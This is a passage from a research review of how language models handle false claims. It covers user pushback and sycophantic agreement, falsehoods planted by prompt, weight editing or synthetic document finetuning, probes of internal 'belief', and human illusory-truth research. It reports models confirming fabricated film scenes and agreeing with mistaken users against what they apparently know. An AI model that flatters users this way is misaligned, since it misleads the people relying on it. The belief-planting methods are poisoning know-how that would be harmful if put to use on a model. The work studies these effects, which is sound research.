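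Including a calculation in Sonnet's earlier reply could make it less likely to change its answer when challenged, whether or not the answer was right. When researchers planted a complete, correct calculation in that reply, pushback made Sonnet abandon the right answer only 4 to 6 points more often, compared with 17 to 32 points when the reply contained just the result. A calculation with a deliberate error also made Sonnet less likely to correct its wrong answer when challenged, though it still corrected a good share of these answers. The benefit of a correct calculation was not clear on a new set of problems.

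On yes-or-no questions, pushback often made models say "no" more, even when the researchers reversed the question so that "no" meant the opposite verdict. The four-message study by Huang, Kwak and An relied on yes-or-no checks, so some of its changed answers may reflect this habit rather than the effect of the claim.

Huang and Zhang's users objected only once, so their experiment doesn't measure persistence. It does show that measuring persistence would require a control without the repeated message and a separate count of corrections.

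### Falsehoods the model had rejected

A model might give in to a user because it doesn't know the answer. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta et al., 2025) reduced this possibility by having models write the falsehoods themselves. Each of five models wrote two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. In a separate conversation, it judged which of its statements were true. Finally, a user chatting about the film or novel mentioned the scenes from the two false statements as favorites.

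In a cruder test on the films, a user asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" and then insisted there was an explicit reference. Only 11.6% of the films mention Hitler by name. The table gives the results for films.

| Model | Judged its own statements correctly | Accepted its own falsehoods | Confirmed a Hitler scene after one message | After one or two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few | 7.8% | 9.2% |
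| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% | 34.1% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% | 46.1% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% | 58.5% | 77.3% |

Gemini was slightly better than Claude at recognizing its own falsehoods, yet it accepted more than half of them when they came from a user, often praising the choice of scene and explaining why it was so memorable. Differences in knowledge can't explain that gap. Part of the reason is probably that a user who shares a favorite scene takes its existence for granted and doesn't ask the model to check. Also, nobody checked all the false claims against the films, so some may have been true by accident.

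The last two columns come closest here to measuring the effect of insistence. GPT-5 failed to confirm a Hitler scene in 53.9% of films after the first message, but confirmed one in about 40% of those after the second. That share was 45% for DeepSeek, 11% for Gemini, 8% for Grok and under 2% for Claude. As in the study by Xu and colleagues, the total number of confirmations could only rise, and there was no control that asked again neutrally. The second message also made the request clearer, so it wasn't pure repetition. But the differences between models are large, and the success rate of the first message doesn't explain them. Gemini confirmed a scene slightly more often than GPT-5 after the first message, but the second message changed a much smaller share of its remaining answers.

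GPT-5 also rejected most of its own falsehoods, but after one message it confirmed a Hitler scene in nearly half of the films. The falsehoods were specific, such as the claim that the hero of *The Shawshank Redemption* is recaptured soon after his escape, which a model can reject by recalling the ending. A passing reference to Hitler could occur in almost any film without contradicting the plot, so rejecting it requires confidence that the model would recall such a line if the film had one.

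## Does the model come to believe the claim, and does reasoning protect it?

A model that changes its answer after reading a false claim may not believe the claim. Suppose a model would normally answer that cakes are usually baked at 350°F, but answers 450°F after reading a page that gives that temperature. It may now represent 450°F as true, as it does facts learned in training. It may be complying, answering 450°F because the page or the user seems to call for that answer, while still representing 350°F as true. Or it may treat the page as a supposition, as people do with the events of a novel they are discussing, and go back to 350°F once the conversation moves on.

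Irrelevant text can also distract a model, as Kim and colleagues found, so some changed answers fit none of these readings. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Six models dropped a correct answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the added text was relevant. A changed answer raises the question of belief only when it is the particular wrong answer that the false claim supports.

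"Belief" here means something researchers can measure, with no assumption about whether models have experiences. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures both what a model says when asked and which action it chooses when it can use software tools. A model that says 450°F but sets the oven to 350°F would have changed by the first measure only. Other tests can help separate the three readings, and the table shows what each one predicts.

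| Test | Belief | Compliance | Supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model a related task that doesn't mention the claim | Uses the claim | Mostly ignores the claim | Uses the claim |
| Challenge the claim, or ask what is really true | Mostly keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| Change who will read the answer | No difference | May answer differently | No difference |
| Look for signs of truth in the model's internal activity | Claim looks true | Claim looks false | Claim looks true until the setting changes |

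### Hiding the answer from the user

Shapira and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on questions that came with a user's false belief about the answer. One version of the prompt said that the user would see the model's answer and might respond, while the other said that only an independent grader would see it. If the models were agreeing to please the user, they should have agreed less when only the grader would see the answer, but the false belief shifted their answers by a similar amount in both versions. The researchers had checked separately that the models understood who would see the answer and used that information when it mattered.

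This is evidence against deliberate flattery, but if training rewarded agreement often enough, a model might agree out of habit no matter who was reading. Both versions of the prompt also said that only factual correctness would count, which may have removed the reason to please the user even when the user was watching.

Changing the instructions has a far larger effect than changing the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped adopting most of the false answers in Jeripity Venkata's study once prompted to use its own knowledge. It evidently still knew the right answers, so its earlier responses fit compliance or supposition better than belief.

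### How deep does a planted fact go?

In October 2025, Slocum, Minder and colleagues, in *Believe It or Not*, proposed a way to measure "belief depth", or how closely a planted falsehood behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Others were false reports of recent events or plausible-sounding technical claims, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.

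The researchers compared three ways of planting a false claim in a model. The first was a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Claude wrote 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The second method edited the weights associated with the claim's subject. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

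The researchers also tested whether the model used a fact in tasks where it mattered only indirectly. For the cake example, they asked for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Direct editing mostly failed these tests, while the prompt and the documents both generally passed, although the absurd facts did worse in the practical tasks.

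The researchers next challenged the planted facts in three ways. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the falsehood, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the falsehood over four turns. Facts planted by prompt often did not hold up, but most of those planted by documents did. The absurd ones again held up less well. A model trained to believe in the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

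The model used the prompted facts like suppositions, relying on them freely until someone questioned them. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model didn't genuinely believe them, which goes a little further than the tests show. The prompt was a single source, whereas the documents were 40,000 apparent sources, and a reasonable believer would more easily give up a belief based on one source. The instruction to ignore what it had been taught may also have worked simply because models learn to follow instructions. The experiment is good evidence that prompted falsehoods are easy to reverse, but weaker evidence that the model never accepted them. It also didn't test falsehoods in retrieved pages, which have less authority than a system prompt.

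### Reading truth from a model's activity

Researchers can also use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the planted claims. For most of them, both the prompt and the documents caused the probe to classify the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, as expected if the model had come to believe the claim.

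A stricter probe gave a different result, catching most of the planted falsehoods. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and, for comparison, included 20 facts they had not planted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects at a time, using any difference that separated planted falsehoods from truths, and tested it on the remaining one. The falsehoods it missed had been planted through documents about recent events, and they included all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

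The model therefore usually represents a prompted falsehood differently from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may not be disbelief, because planted facts might carry some other mark of how they got there. One strict probe they examined relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which hints that planted facts can resemble suppositions.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a reason to distrust the simpler kind of probe. They trained one on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions about basic science and similar subjects. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the probe's classifications reversed too. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the model was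 supposed to give, which is usually the true one. A probe with this flaw can't distinguish belief from compliance, and the standard probe in the belief-depth study may well have had the same flaw.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day examples when training their main probes. They measured how well a probe separated true from false answers with a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

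The margin is positive when the probe scores true answers higher than false ones, and negative when it scores false ones higher. The researchers replayed scripted conversations in which the model either claimed to be conscious or began by describing the power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for unrelated science questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's subject. A different model had written the model's lines, but this made little difference.

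Two further tests suggest that the model hadn't adopted new beliefs. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one said they were conscious and the other denied it, and the probe's output flipped with each change of speaker. The output hardly changed after a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. A belief shouldn't alternate with the speaker, and the researchers favor the explanation that the model was playing a role. This is close to the supposition reading, although the story's weak effect means that a model doesn't temporarily treat everything in its context as true. It seems to matter whether the model has earlier statements of its own to stay consistent with. A retrieved page contains no such statements, so these results may not carry over to retrieval. The researchers also tested only a few conversations and didn't show that the signal they measured affects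 the model's answers.

An earlier paper, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), tested how models combine a stated premise with their own judgment. It gave small models a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" and used probes to measure how true they found "The children are wet". A model could accept the premise because the text asserts it, and would then respond differently if the text said the premise was incorrect. Or it could rely on its own judgment of the premise, and what the text said about the premise's truth should then make no difference. The probes generally responded to the premises, but unrelated sentences often affected them too, and the kinds of errors varied with the model, the data and the layer. Shifting a premise towards "true" inside the model also affected the conclusion, so the signal the probes measure probably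 plays some part in how models draw inferences.

A probe may read a signal that the model doesn't use. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) reports a test in which a probe could tell almost perfectly whether a prompt presented a claim as authoritative. Presenting the claim that way changed how often the model followed it by 45 to 49 percentage points, but altering the signal at any single layer changed that rate by at most 4 points.

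### Parts that carry context and parts that carry memory

Some researchers have tried to find the components that determine whether a model answers from the context or from its own knowledge. Most of this work concerns attention heads, small parts of a model that move information from earlier words to the one it is processing. A large model has thousands of them. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) estimated how much each head contributed to the remembered answer and to the answer in the context. It labeled the top 5% for each "memory heads" and "context heads", and concluded that the conflict occurs where information from the two groups meets.

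Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can favor the model's memory in one prompt and the context in another, so switching off a fixed set of heads may not reliably make a model rely on one over the other. They tested Gemma-2B on false claims about capital cities. When the claim was a single sentence, switching off any one of four influential heads made the false answer more likely, by 11 to 18 percentage points. When the same kind of claim came in a coherent passage, switching off either of two of those heads made the false answer less likely, by 13 and 17 points.

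Combining changes that worked separately could also weaken their effect. With the coherent passage, the model gave the right capital a probability of only 3%. Switching off the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and switching off three raised it to 24%, but switching off ten raised it to only 14%. Li and colleagues suggest that what a head does depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so changing one head also changes what later heads do. Their own method runs the model twice, recording the output of a few heads that helped in every kind of conflict, then adding scaled copies of that output in the second run. This almost completely reversed the models' tendency to give the false answer, even after coherent passages.

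Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models comply with mistaken users without believing them. Pandey identified the attention heads that responded most to whether a statement was true, and those that responded most to whether a user's opinion was right. In 12 open models, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, so these heads evidently help the model resist wrong opinions. Its accuracy in judging statements hardly changed (69% before, 70% after).

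These measurements aren't enough to support the title's claim, because they average over all prompts with a wrong opinion, and Gemma-2-2B resisted most of those. The "this is wrong" signal may therefore come mainly from cases in which the model didn't agree with the user. A direct test would look for the signal only in cases where the model agreed. Two versions of Llama 70B that share the same original training provide better support. The later version agreed with mistaken users about a tenth as often, but it still had the shared heads. Further training seems to have changed what the model did with the signal without removing it.

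Shapira and colleagues found evidence that agreeing with users is partly the same process as learning from context. In two small models, they identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported agreement with mistaken users, and set them to zero. The models then followed users less often, and their general abilities barely changed. But they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, even when these would have corrected a mistake. Repeating the search using only claims from reliable sources found about a third of the same weights, compared with 70% to 85% when the search used new examples of agreement with users. This large but far from complete overlap is consistent with Kumar and Chopra's finding that deference to sources and deference to users are partly separate.

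The evidence gives some support for compliance when a user states an opinion, and for supposition when a prompt sets up a situation for the model to work within. It gives good support for belief in the full sense only when the falsehood was trained into the model's weights. But these studies used different models and different kinds of falsehood, and none applied all four tests in the table to the same false claim in a retrieved document.

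### Are larger models harder to mislead?

Larger models tend to rely more on what they already know, though the tendency is weak. Naphade measured how far retrieved documents moved ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 of the GroupQA questions. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights. The best-fitting curve was

average shift in the probability of "yes" = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

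The fit gives a shift of 18 percentage points for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 12 for one with 70 billion. Doubling a model's size lowers the shift by only 6.5%, and halving the shift would take a model about 1,300 times as large. The fit's R² is 0.472, so size accounts for slightly less than half of the variation among the ten models. The curve is too shallow to match Naphade's description of larger models as needing "exponentially stronger evidence".

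Naphade also reports that DeepSeek-R1-8B moved 7.5 points and Llama-3.1-70B only 0.7, but this comparison is probably wrong. The curve predicts about 12 points for a model of Llama's size. The reported figures are also close to the changes in each model's average probability of "yes" over all questions, where shifts towards "yes" on some questions would cancel out shifts towards "no" on others.

*Memory vs. Context?* found the same tendency in 31 models that had to choose between a remembered fact and a false sentence. The rank correlation between a model's size and its rate of remembered answers was 0.53, where 1 would mean that a larger model always gave them more often than a smaller one. Part of this correlation arises because larger models know more. It was 0.81 for questions about who wrote a book, which many of the smaller models couldn't answer at all. For capitals and official languages,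 which all but the smallest models mostly knew, it was 0.48 and 0.43. These lower figures better indicate whether size itself makes a model harder to mislead.

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, had no consistent effect on how often models gave remembered answers. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it raised the rate by 20.9 points in the Ministral-3 models and lowered it by 12.7 in Qwen3. For capitals alone, it raised the rate by 41.4 points in Ministral-3 and lowered it by 10.0 in Qwen3. The versions of Ministral-3 trained to reason gave remembered answers 5.0 points less often than the untuned versions. This is weak evidence about reasoning itself, because the main test used only the first ten tokens of each reply, which left almost no room for reasoning.

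Larger models can also be more affected by a long conversation. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed their conversations to smaller Gemma models, the internal signs of truth changed somewhat less in the 12-billion-parameter model than in the 27-billion one, and very little in the 4-billion one. A larger model may be better at working out what is expected of it in a long conversation, and so adapt more, even if a single false sentence affects it less.

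### Does thinking longer help?

Many models can write out reasoning before they answer, and developers can often choose how much. Reasoning can help a model detect that a claim conflicts with what it learned in training, but it can also lead the model to work out what would follow if the claim were true and build an answer on that. Zhou and colleagues tested four models at two reasoning settings in MedMisBench and found that more reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others.

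| Model | Settings | Flip rate with less reasoning | Flip rate with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None, medium | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low, medium | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low, high | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal, medium | 37.5% | 54.0% |

Reasoning also changes which questions a model gets right at first, and only those count towards its flip rate. GPT-5.4 answered 74.9% correctly without reasoning and 81.3% with it. The false claim made it lose about the same number of right answers either way, 29.7 per 100 questions without reasoning and 29.3 with it, so its flip rate fell mainly because it had more right answers to begin with.

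The same adjustment can't explain Flash-Lite's result, because more reasoning improved the model's medical knowledge but weakened its resistance to the false claim. Its unaided accuracy rose from 71.0% to 77.6%, but the false claim also overturned more of its right answers, 41.9 per 100 questions instead of 26.6. Even if reasoning only added right answers and the false claim overturned all 6.6 of the additional ones, the flip rate on the questions it could already answer would still have risen from 37.5% to about 50%.

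Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 more when the prompt contained a supporting sentence for every option, including a true one for the right answer. With those prompts, reasoning cut its flip rate from 8.0% to 4.2%. A plausible explanation is that a model can compare conflicting statements with each other, but can only use a single false rule as a premise. If so, the Gemini results show models reasoning competently from a false premise. Testing this explanation would require reading the reasoning behind the flipped answers at both settings.

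Wan and colleagues report that the reasoning model Qwen-Turbo was more susceptible to the fabricated evidence in MisBelief, with belief ratings 23.1% higher than those of standard counterparts. That finding covers only one model, and the ratings across models don't show a clear pattern. After three revisions of the evidence, GPT-3.5-turbo, which doesn't reason before answering, gave an average rating of 3.69 out of 5, while Qwen-Turbo's was no higher than 3.64. GPT-5, which does reason, gave 3.47, below the 3.58 of Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't. These models differ in much besides reasoning, so isolating its effect would require comparing the same model with and without it.

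Naphade made such a comparison and found that asking models to reason step by step changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in this average too, so it could hide many changed answers.

The effect of reasoning differed most between models in the approval experiment by Yao and colleagues. When the customer's false claim came with a new request, reasoning eliminated DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's wrong approvals but made Seed-2.0-Mini's more common, although both had a rule that would have led them to the right decision if they had reasoned from it.

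Reasoning seems to offer even less protection once a falsehood is in the weights. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on documents that planted six false facts, then had it look for contradictions while reasoning at increasing length, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the four methods they tried consistently weakened its belief in them. In one case the model noted that people commonly recommend baking cakes at 350°F, considered both that and the planted 450°F, and settled on 450°F. Once it had reached a conclusion, true or false, it rarely reversed it later in the same reasoning.

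## Are people persuaded by the same things?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied what makes people believe a message. They have varied many of the features that researchers now vary in prompts, such as who makes a claim, how plausible and detailed it is, and how often it appears. Comparing the two sets of results can show whether models respond to false claims as people do. Researchers who use models in place of people to simulate how misinformation spreads need to know this. It also matters for designing defenses, because a person and a model may accept the same false claim for different reasons, in which case a defense that protects one may not protect the other.

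### Hearing a claim again

*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) was the first paper to demonstrate the illusory truth effect. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, students rated how certain they were that 60 plausible statements were true or false. The statements covered subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and few students would have known whether they were true. Some statements appeared in all three sessions. The students became more confident that these repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while their ratings of the others stayed the same.

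Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies found that truth ratings were 0.53 standard deviations higher for repeated statements than for new ones, and 0.39 higher than for the same statements when people first rated them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some studies that found little or no effect were never published. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, people would rate a repeated statement as truer than a comparable new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

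The effect was weaker for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements such as trivia (0.41). It nearly vanished (0.10) when people had to judge whether a statement was true the first time they saw it. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that this protection wears off after about two days, which may explain why the original experiment still found the effect even though students judged truth every time. Its sessions were two weeks apart. General warnings that some statements were false made no detectable difference.

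People find a statement more believable the more often they see it, although the second encounter adds the most. Hassan and Barber (2021) found this in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, where they showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first read the statements. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones at every interval, with overall averages of 4.52 and 4.14, though the gap shrank over time.

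Most psychologists explain the effect of repetition by processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to take in. A statement is easier to take in the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth without noticing where it came from. The habit has some basis, since coherent arguments are also easier to follow than incoherent ones. The best evidence comes from experiments that make a statement easier to process without repeating it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* describes studies in which people were more inclined to believe a statement because its color contrast made it easier to read. Researchers have also reversed the effect by teaching people to associate ease with falsehood.

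A newer account, the referential theory, puts more weight on memory. According to this theory, reading a statement strengthens the links between the concepts it mentions, and people judge a statement by how well those concepts fit together. The two accounts are compatible, because well-connected concepts should also be easier to process.

### Does knowing the answer help?

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a statement made people believe it more, even when it contradicted something they knew. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition works only when people don't know the answer.

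They also compared two accounts of what happens in a reader's mind. In the first, people search their memory and go by how easy the statement feels only if they find nothing. In the second, an easy statement gets the answer "true" before any search begins. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that they go by ease, and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. For a false statement, the two accounts predict

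knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: P("true") = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose K is 90%, G is 50%, and repetition raises F from 0% to 10%. If knowledge comes first, the share of people who call the falsehood true rises from 5% to 5.5%. If ease comes first, it rises from 5% to 14.5%. When nobody knows anything about the subject, K is zero and both accounts predict a rise from 50% to 55%, so experiments on obscure trivia can't distinguish between them.

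The 2015 data fitted the second account better. But *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) argues that the comparison assumed people recognize a falsehood as easily as a truth. Without that assumption, the two accounts fitted the existing data about equally well. Its experiment with 198 people included falsehoods nearly everyone would recognize. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on implausible ones, and only the knowledge-first account fitted the results.

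In a second experiment, with 126 students, a hint that reminded them of the relevant facts made them much more accurate but did not clearly reduce the effect of repetition. Knowledge therefore seems to give some protection, but not the complete protection psychologists once assumed.

Implausibility has a similar role. *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) used fake-news headlines as they had appeared on Facebook. Seeing a headline once made people rate it as more accurate, both later in the same session and a week later, even when a label said that fact-checkers disputed the story. But repetition had no effect on entirely implausible statements, such as "The Earth is a perfect square". *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites later experiments that did find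 an effect for highly implausible claims. Perhaps the effect exists but is hard to detect because nearly everybody gives such claims the lowest possible rating.

### Trusted sources and trivial details

Hovland and Weiss published the classic experiment on sources in 1951. Students read articles on questions such as whether atomic submarines were feasible. The researchers attributed each article either to a source the students trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or to one they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Trusted sources produced an immediate net shift of opinion towards the article in about 23% of cases, compared with 7% for distrusted ones. The students learned the facts in the articles equally well either way.

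Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Psychologists call the delayed rise the sleeper effect, and a common explanation is that people remember a claim after they stop connecting it with its source. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín found it mainly under certain conditions, such as when people learned that the source was unreliable only after reading the message.

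The immediate advantage of credible sources is much better established. Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of experiments found that credible sources usually persuade more, with exceptions such as audiences that already agree with the message. Source information can also counteract repetition. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, telling people at first exposure that a source was unreliable reduced the effect of repetition by about 0.73 standard deviations, enough to make repeated statements seem less true than new ones. That estimate is based on only 16 results. The paper gives 0.73 as the effect that remains, but this matches its other results only if it is the size of the reduction.

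Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could outweigh the quality of a source in models. No human experiment described here compared the two in that way, so it isn't clear whether the same is true of people.

The best-known human evidence on detail comes from mock trials. In a 1989 paper, Bell and Loftus had people read a summary of a robbery and murder case. In some versions an eyewitness named the particular store items in an unimportant part of the scene, and in others the eyewitness described them only in general terms. The details had nothing to do with who committed the crime, but they influenced judgments of guilt. People apparently reasoned that a witness who remembered such small things must also remember the culprit's face well. The effect was largest when a witness for the other side testified that she couldn't remember the details.

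People can be wrong to infer that a witness who remembers more detail is more reliable. In a staged theft that Wells and Leippe reported in 1981, witnesses who correctly identified the thief remembered less about the surroundings than those who picked the wrong person, perhaps because they had spent more time looking at the thief. Bell and Loftus changed only the detail in the testimony, so their test is cleaner than any yet done with models. It shows that detail makes a witness more credible, but not that a precise false claim can overturn something a person already knows.

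### Who believes misinformation?

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true. People were right 68% of the time and did about equally well on true and false headlines.

The researchers separated discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from response bias, a general leaning towards "true" or "false". A simple error count mixes the two. For example, someone who calls every headline false never believes misinformation but has no discrimination. Experiments that give models only false claims also fail to separate discrimination from response bias.

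Average discrimination was 1.19 on the researchers' scale. It was higher among people who scored well on a test of analytical thinking (by 0.66) and among older people (by 0.38), and lower among Republicans than Democrats (by 0.42). The researchers note that misinformation tends to favor conservative positions, which may explain part of the political gap. Education had no clear effect on discrimination, though more educated people were slightly more inclined to call headlines true. Showing a headline's source improved discrimination by 0.44, so people evidently got useful information from it, whereas the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested with named news sites mostly did not.

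People were far more likely to call a headline true if they said they had seen it before, but they were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. This finding relies on self-reports from only six studies, and some people may have called a headline familiar because they already believed it. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* adds a third factor, myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that suit one's own side more readily than others. This bias is clear in the pooled data among both Democrats and Republicans.

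### Are people gullible or vigilant?

Gilbert and colleagues argued in 1990 that people automatically accept a statement as they understand it, and then need extra effort to reject it. In one of their experiments, people read invented definitions of foreign words and learned after each one whether it was true. When a second task interrupted them, they later remembered more of the false definitions as true, but not more of the true ones as false.

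Sperber and colleagues took the opposite view in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They argued that communication could have evolved only if listeners gained from it on average. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. They concluded that people must protect themselves by judging whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning (vigilance towards the source) and by checking whether a claim fits what they already believe (vigilance towards the content). They also objected that Gilbert's definitions gave people no reason to care whether the definitions were true and no knowledge to check them against. Hasson and colleagues had found in 2005 that Gilbert's effect disappeared with statements that would be informative if false.

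Critics reply that people are too bad at catching liars for vigilance to make testimony reliable. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Bond and DePaulo found an average success rate of 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The philosopher Michaelian concluded in a 2013 paper that testimony is mostly reliable because speakers are mostly honest. Sperber answered that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. A liar who fools someone today may still lose their reputation when the facts come out. Lie-detection experiments, in which strangers watch short recordings, end too soon to measure this.

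Sperber's reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both honest speakers and exposed liars then count as evidence for it. The illusory truth effect is also hard for the theory to explain, since repeating a claim gives no new reason to believe it. Still, the effect is small, and clear information that a claim is false can remove it. Neither extreme fits the evidence as well as the view that listeners use fairly good but imperfect cues.

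### Giving a model the human experiment

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, gave the same repetition test to 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness, then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen. The four kinds of rating let the researchers check whether repetition specifically made statements seem truer or raised every rating.

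They fitted the results with a line:

rating when seen before = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating when new, on a scale from 1 to 6. The offset is the effect on a statement with a middling rating, and the tilt shows how the effect changes with r. For truth, people had an offset of 0.26 and a tilt of −0.15, while GPT-3 had an offset of 0.54 and a tilt of −0.18. A statement that people rated 2 when new would gain about half a point, while one they rated 5 would gain almost nothing. Some tilt would appear even if the effect were the same for every statement, because statements that score low partly by chance tend to score higher the next time.

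Repetition did not significantly raise the other three ratings in either group. It also had no effect on truth ratings when participants had already rated the statement for truth, which matches other human studies with short delays. GPT-3's larger offset isn't good evidence that it was more susceptible, since the margins of error overlap.

The same paper compares GPT-3 with 7,286 people from 15 countries who had read a news story about the economy in an earlier study. The story was more persuasive to both people and GPT-3 when it blamed politicians, and less persuasive when it blamed immigrants. But the two effects were about six and eight times as large in GPT-3. In people, resentment about being treated unfairly also changed how strongly the blame motivated them to act, and GPT-3 showed no sign of this. A model can therefore reproduce the direction of a human effect, including one that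 surprised the original researchers, without reproducing its size or how it varies from person to person.

### Four models, four patterns

GPT-3 matched people on repetition, but newer models did not. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák had four small models play social media users. Each model scrolled through five feeds of four posts and could comment on a post, reshare it or ignore it. One statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7, with the feeds still in its context. The models gave 336,000 ratings across 100 statements. The table shows how much higher or lower the repeated statements scored than the new ones.

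| Rating | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |

The researchers conclude that only Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than any others. They attribute Qwen's pattern to mere exposure, a general liking for familiar things. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly. Llama's rose slightly while its other ratings fell. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers call this a small illusory truth effect, so including Llama would bring the number of models showing the effect to two.

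Even Gemma's result is doubtful. The researchers also estimated how much repetition would raise the scores of a statement that scored exactly 4, the middle of the scale, when new. The estimated increases were 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance in one set of runs, and 0.92 and 0.82 in another. Repetition therefore raised truth and importance by about the same amount when the initial scores were equal. The average gain was probably larger for truth because the statements started lower on truth than on importance, which left truth more room to rise. In the people Griffin tested, repetition raised only truth.

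A model that had reshared a post might also rate it highly to stay consistent with what it had just done. Comparing posts that the models reshared with posts they ignored would help to test this. The other posts in the feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, as much as the statements themselves did, while repetition, the kind of rating and the choice of model together accounted for 6%. A simulation of how misinformation spreads could show a large repetition effect or none, depending on which of these models it used.

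### Arguments about everyday situations

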